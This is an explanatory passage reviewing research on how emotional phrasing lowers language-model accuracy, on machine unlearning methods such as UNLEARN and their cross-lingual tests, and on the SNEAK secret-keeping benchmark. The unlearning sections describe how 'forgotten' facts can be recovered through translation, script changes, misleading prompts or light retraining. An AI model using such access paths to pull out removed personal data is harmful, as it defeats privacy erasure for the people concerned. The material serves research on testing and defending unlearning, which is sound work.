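The emotion labels are also unreliable. A passage entered the dataset only if three language models agreed on its main emotion. On a yes-or-no question, these unanimous labels matched the human majority only 66% of the time.

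Reichman and colleagues also tried to make models less sensitive to tone. During LoRA training, the model sees the same passage in two emotional versions. At each layer, the method removes the part of the hidden state that lies in the emotion subspace:

h′ = (I − VVᵀ)(h − μ)

Here μ is the average hidden state, the columns of V are the subspace's directions, and I is the identity matrix. The remainder should be the passage's content, which should be the same in both versions. Training therefore minimises the error on the answer plus a penalty for differences in size or direction between the two remainders. The model can still represent the anger, but the anger should have less effect on the rest of its processing.

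When models were trained on Natural Questions, a standard dataset with neutral passages, this method beat plain LoRA by an average of about 3 percentage points across four test sets. When they were trained on tweets or television dialogue, the gains were smaller on the same kind of text and larger on other kinds.

The exception is AURA-QA itself. These are the scores of models that both trained and took the test on it:

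| Model | Plain LoRA | Emotional rewrites only | Rewrites and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 49.9% | 36.2% | 44.6% |
| Ministral | 51.7% | 44.2% | 43.5% |
| OLMo 2 | 47.4% | 39.2% | 42.6% |

All three models scored 5 to 8 points lower with the full method than with plain LoRA. Judging by the middle column, the synthetic rewrites seem to have caused most of the drop, and the penalty seems to have reversed some of it in two models. Plain LoRA looks like the better choice for a developer who already has good training examples of emotional text.

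### The same sum in a different mood

In *TEMPER*, Dokme, Reichman and Heck (2026) offer cleaner evidence by keeping the question fixed. They rewrote each of 900 arithmetic and science problems in six emotions, keeping the quantities the same. In one problem, Elvis drives west for 5 hours and then east for 8, at 18 miles per hour, and the question is how far he is from home. A small Qwen model correctly answered 54 miles. When the wording expressed disgust, with "revolting" hours and a "pathetic" speed, the model added the two distances and answered 234.

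The paper reports a loss of 2 to 10 percentage points across 18 models. On GSM8K, a standard set of school arithmetic problems, the open models' average score fell from 78.6% to 73.5%. Stronger models lost less; GPT-5.4, the newest one tested, fell from 97.0% to 95.8%. Disgust lowered scores the most and joy the least.

Dokme and colleagues checked whether any odd wording would have the same effect. Plain paraphrases, archaic language and bureaucratic language caused no consistent drop. But gross descriptions without emotion words lowered scores by about 3.5 points, so part of the problem may be distraction by vivid details rather than emotion. The test also uses the most heavily altered of several accurate rewrites, and a real user's annoyance will often be milder.

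Rewriting the problems in neutral language again corrected about 70% of the errors that emotional wording had caused. Some of those errors might have disappeared after any rewording, and on GSM8K the neutral rewriting did not improve GPT-5.4's results. Telling models to ignore emotional language was less reliable. It helped two of eight models and made five worse. A neutral rewrite could still be useful for a small model on a phone, provided the assistant also keeps the original message, since it needs the user's tone to decide how to respond.

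## Can an assistant be made to forget or withhold information?

A language model can learn things from its training text that its owner later has to remove, such as a medical file leaked onto the web or instructions for making a poison. Deleting a customer from a pharmacy's database is easy because each customer has a row, but what a model learned about one person is stored among billions of weights that also hold everything else it learned.

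European privacy law (the GDPR) gives people a right, within limits, to have companies erase their personal data. The surest way to erase data from a model is to retrain it without that data. In their survey *Unlearning in LLMs*, Lizzo and Heck (2026) consider retraining infeasible for most large models. Meta's Llama 2 70B took about 1.7 million processor-hours to train, and Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance that a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to build. Machine unlearning is an attempt to remove chosen information from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Heck hopes it will also reduce harmful and biased answers.

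### How UNLEARN works

Lizzo and Heck (2024) present the lab's own method in *UNLEARN Efficient Removal of Knowledge in Large Language Models*. The method treats a skill as a subspace of the model's weights, whereas the lab's emotion work looked for subspaces in the hidden states.

The first step produces a set of matrices that encode the skill. The method replaces the model's weights with random numbers and trains the first layer on examples of the skill, while the other layers stay fixed. When results on held-out examples stop improving, it freezes that layer and trains the next. Each trained matrix is the product of two thin ones, as in LoRA, which limits it to 16 directions, though four worked nearly as well.

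The second step protects similar skills. If t is a direction that belongs to the unwanted skill and u is one that belongs to a similar skill, the method computes

t′ = t − [(t·u) / (u·u)] u

Suppose t is (3, 4) and u is (1, 0). Then t·u is 3 and u·u is 1, so the part of t that lies along u is (3, 0). Subtracting it from t leaves (0, 4), which is at right angles to u. Taking (0, 4) out of the model should therefore not affect anything that depends only on u.

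In the last step, the method rebuilds each matrix from these corrected directions and subtracts it from the original weights:

W′ = W − T′

It isn't obvious why this works. Two networks that start from different random weights usually store the same skill in different directions, so matrices trained among random weights may not line up with the finished model. Lizzo and Heck don't explain why they would, and the main evidence that they do is that the subtraction has the intended effect.

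### Removing maths problems from Llama 2

Lizzo and Heck tried to remove Llama 2 70B's ability to solve GSM8K, the school maths problems that the lab later rewrote in emotional language. They wanted to keep plain arithmetic. These are the scores, along with those of two earlier methods that run training in reverse to increase the model's errors on chosen material:

| Version | Maths problems (remove) | Arithmetic (keep) |
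|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.483 | 0.991 |
| UNLEARN without the second step | 0.017 | 0.633 |
| Full UNLEARN | 0.087 | 0.956 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.052 | 0.574 |
| Knowledge Unlearning | 0.043 | 0.487 |

According to the preprint's abstract, the method can forget 96% of the targeted knowledge while keeping other knowledge within 2.5% of the original. That result comes from the version without the second step, and "other knowledge" there means unrelated tasks such as classifying film reviews. The same version lowered the arithmetic score by more than a third. The full method lowered the maths score by 82% and the arithmetic score by about 3.5%, still a far better result than earlier methods achieved.

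Lizzo and Heck (2025) published a revised version under the same title, with the same scores for both forms of UNLEARN. The revision adds a setting for mixing the protected and unprotected matrices. One mixture lowered the maths score by 91% and the arithmetic score by 11%.

The method did much worse the other way round. When Lizzo and Heck tried to remove arithmetic and keep the maths problems, full UNLEARN only reduced the arithmetic score from 0.991 to 0.825. They attribute this to arithmetic lying entirely inside the subspace for maths problems. In the two-vector example, this is like trying to remove (3, 0) while protecting (1, 0), which leaves nothing to subtract. The failure is awkward for the published version, which is no longer mainly about privacy. It proposes removing skills that a model could leave to outside tools, and arithmetic is one of its main examples.

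The test also removes a whole skill, while a person who invokes privacy law wants a company to remove a few facts. Lizzo and Heck left removing individual facts for later work.

Adding the same matrices in the last step, instead of subtracting them, can give the model a skill. Lizzo and Heck call this LEARN. It raised the smaller Llama 2 7B's average score on a set of legal tasks from 48.0 to 67.0, about the same as LoRA's 66.8. Lizzo and Heck write in both versions of the paper that LEARN doesn't harm similar tasks, but they report only the legal scores.

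Heck told the Georgia Research Alliance that the lab has received a patent for its unlearning work. A January 2026 paper still lists a US application, titled "Task-specific modification of pre-trained language models".

### A test with invented authors

That January paper, *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models* (Lizzo and Heck, 2026), is about forgetting facts rather than skills. It builds on TOFU, which *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) describes as a standard testbed. TOFU contains 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors. Because the authors are invented, a model can't already know about them. Researchers fine-tune a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget some, in this case a tenth.

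Lizzo and Heck translated the questions into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese and wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in Latin letters as well. They call the result cTOFU. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 examples per version and passed at least 93% of them.

Ideally, the model would behave as if it had never seen the forgotten authors, so TOFU compares it with a reference model trained only on the others. For each question, TOFU measures how probable wrong answers are under each model relative to a correct one. A statistical test then compares the two sets of results and gives a p-value, the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models behaved alike. The unlearned model passes if p is above 0.1.

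These results are for Llama 3, with unlearning and testing both in English. Utility combines nine measures of what the model can still do, and it is zero if any of them is zero.

| Method | What it does | Utility | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 0.623 | near 0 |
| Gradient ascent | Raises errors on the forgotten authors | 0.000 | near 0 |
| KL minimisation | Does the same, but tries to stay close to the original elsewhere | 0.000 | near 0 |
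| Gradient difference | Raises errors on the forgotten authors and lowers them on the rest | 0.587 | near 0 |
| Preference optimisation | Trains the model to prefer other answers | 0.536 | near 0 |
| NPO | Makes the remembered answers less preferred | 0.230 | 0.029 |
| FLAT | Favours stock replies over remembered answers | 0.610 | 0.084 |
| UNLEARN | Subtracts a subspace from the weights | 0.605 | 0.257 |

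UNLEARN was the only method to pass, and it kept 97% of the model's utility. But FLAT came close, with slightly higher utility, and it passed on the older Llama 2 (0.113). The figures need some care because the January paper gives two p values for UNLEARN on the same English test with another model, Mixtral, 0.334 in one table and 0.215 in another.

### Why a pass doesn't prove deletion

A pass means only that the test found no clear difference from the reference model. The January paper wrongly calls this "statistically significant forgetting", when a significant result would be a fail. It also says the comparison is with the original model, but a pass would then mean that nothing had changed. A later paper by Lizzo and Heck describes the test correctly.

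The test detects a difference more easily when it includes more questions. Before any unlearning, Llama 3 scored 0.001 when the test covered 1% of the authors and practically zero when it covered 10%. With few questions, a model could pass while retaining a good deal of what it was supposed to forget.

A failing result is also ambiguous, because a low p-value can mean either that the facts are still there or that the unlearning damaged something else. Gradient ascent badly damaged Llama 3, and the model failed because it behaved nothing like a healthy model that had never been trained on facts about the authors.

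### Asking again in Hindi

Lizzo and Heck then used UNLEARN to remove the authors from Llama 3 in English and tested it in the other languages it supports:

| Language of the test | p | Utility kept |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 97% |
| Italian | 0.249 | 85% |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 86% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 0.174 | 78% |
| Hindi in its own script | 0.040 | 69% |

The model passed everywhere except in native-script Hindi. Unlearning in native-script Hindi transferred even less well, because the model then passed in that script but failed in English (p of about 0.002). The failure in English is more serious in practice, since many people could ask in English.

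The other methods did worse. FLAT nearly passed in English but scored close to zero when Lizzo and Heck switched the test to Spanish. Using a newer model, Llama 4, didn't fix the Hindi problem either. Native-script Hindi rose to 0.085 but still failed, and Hindi in Latin letters fell from a pass to a fail, at 0.095. Native-script Hindi did pass, at 0.123, after unlearning in all the other languages together, so a company that has to remove information from a model would benefit from unlearning it in several languages.

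The January paper concludes that UNLEARN forgets reliably across languages. *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (Lizzo and Heck, October 2026) reinterprets the same results as a warning that forgetting can fail when the language changes, so it doesn't count as independent confirmation.

The warning seems right, but the claim that the facts remained accessible in Hindi is slightly overstated. Llama 3 lost almost a third of its utility in native-script Hindi, so some of that failure may come from damage to the model. Neither paper reports how many Hindi questions about the forgotten authors the model still answers correctly, which would be the natural check.

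### What the languages share

To see why the results vary by language, Lizzo and Heck compared the subspaces that UNLEARN finds for the same facts in each language and found that they overlapped a good deal. When they removed only the shared part, the model passed in every language and kept most of its utility. Removing only the part specific to one language made the model pass in that language and had little effect on the others.

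This suggests that a model stores a fact mostly in a part shared across languages and retrieves it through a smaller part specific to each language. Removing either part would then be enough to stop an answer in a given language, but only removing the shared part would work in every language. But a developer needs the facts in several languages to find the shared part, and the result doesn't show whether the same holds for languages nobody tested.

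### Three levels of testing

The October paper separates two goals. Behavioural forgetting means that a model appears to have forgotten something when researchers ask it a fixed set of questions. The stricter goal, information inaccessibility, means that nobody can recover the information by any of a stated range of methods. Lizzo and Heck call each way of getting at the same information an access path, such as a paraphrase, a translation or a trick question.

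They propose three levels of testing. Suppose a model learned from a leaked file that a named pharmacy customer takes lithium, and was then made to unlearn it. At the first level, testers ask about it in the same wording used for the unlearning, which is roughly what most benchmarks do now. At the second, they rephrase the question, translate it or put it in an image. At the third, they try to extract the answer, for example with misleading prompts or by retraining the model slightly to see whether the fact comes back.

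Lizzo and Heck have results only for translation and script, which belong to the second level. They also say that no amount of testing can certify deletion. A company can, however, state which access paths it has tried. If an assistant looks things up in documents, those documents are also an access path. If the leaked file is still among them, the assistant can retrieve the fact however thoroughly the developers removed it from the weights.

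The October paper lists other limits. Its cross-language analysis covers one method, and another might fail by a different amount. It covers five languages and leaves out those with little training data. The facts are invented and were added to the models through fine-tuning. A real person's details, which may have appeared many times in a model's original training data, could be stored differently and be harder to remove.

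### Keeping a secret

An assistant sometimes needs information that it shouldn't repeat. A pharmacy's assistant, for example, needs a customer's medication list to arrange a refill, but it shouldn't disclose that list to a neighbour who calls. Unlearning the list would leave it unable to arrange the refill, so the assistant has to withhold the information instead.

*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) tests a related ability with a task based on the party game *The Chameleon*. A model sees a category and up to 12 words from it, one of which is the secret word, and writes a message of at most five words. An "ally" who knows the secret word must pick this message out from among five decoys, and a "chameleon" who doesn't know it tries to guess it. For the secret word "hat", "rabbit" is a good message because it makes sense to someone thinking of a hat but doesn't give the word away. "Fetch" is a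 poor message for "dog" because the chameleon guesses "dog" almost every time.

Three language models take turns playing both listeners. Utility measures how well the ally does and leakage how well the chameleon does, each on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score is

utility × (1 − leakage)

which Avsian and Heck multiply by 100. The full test has 1,394 secret words. These are some of the results:

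| Who wrote the message | Utility | Leakage | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 91.3 | 33.8 | 59.2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92.2 | 59.2 | 34.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.4 | 69.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |

Gemma had the best score of the nine models. Having it write a second message based on its first raised its score to 40.8. The second message cut leakage to 26.4, below the human figure, but also lowered utility to 63.3. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.5, barely above the 6.7 for a random word. This looks more like a problem with the setup than a lack of skill.

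The gap between people and models is probably smaller than it looks. For each of 117 secret words, Avsian and Heck counted only the best of three people's messages, while each model had one try.

The instructions also differed, which may matter more. The models were told to hint strongly at the secret and to think about what "uniquely characterizes" it. The people were told to make the word hard for an outsider to guess, and to avoid its most distinctive feature if that would give it away. A model that wrote "fetch" for "dog" was arguably following its instructions. In a fair comparison, models and people would get the same instructions.

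SNEAK is closer to tutoring, one of the uses the lab has in mind, than to the pharmacy. A tutor has to know the answer to give a hint that doesn't reveal it. The pharmacy's assistant has no reason to hint. Its developers can keep the prescription out of the model's prompt until the caller has proved who they are, so they don't have to rely on the model to withhold it from a neighbour who asks a clever question.
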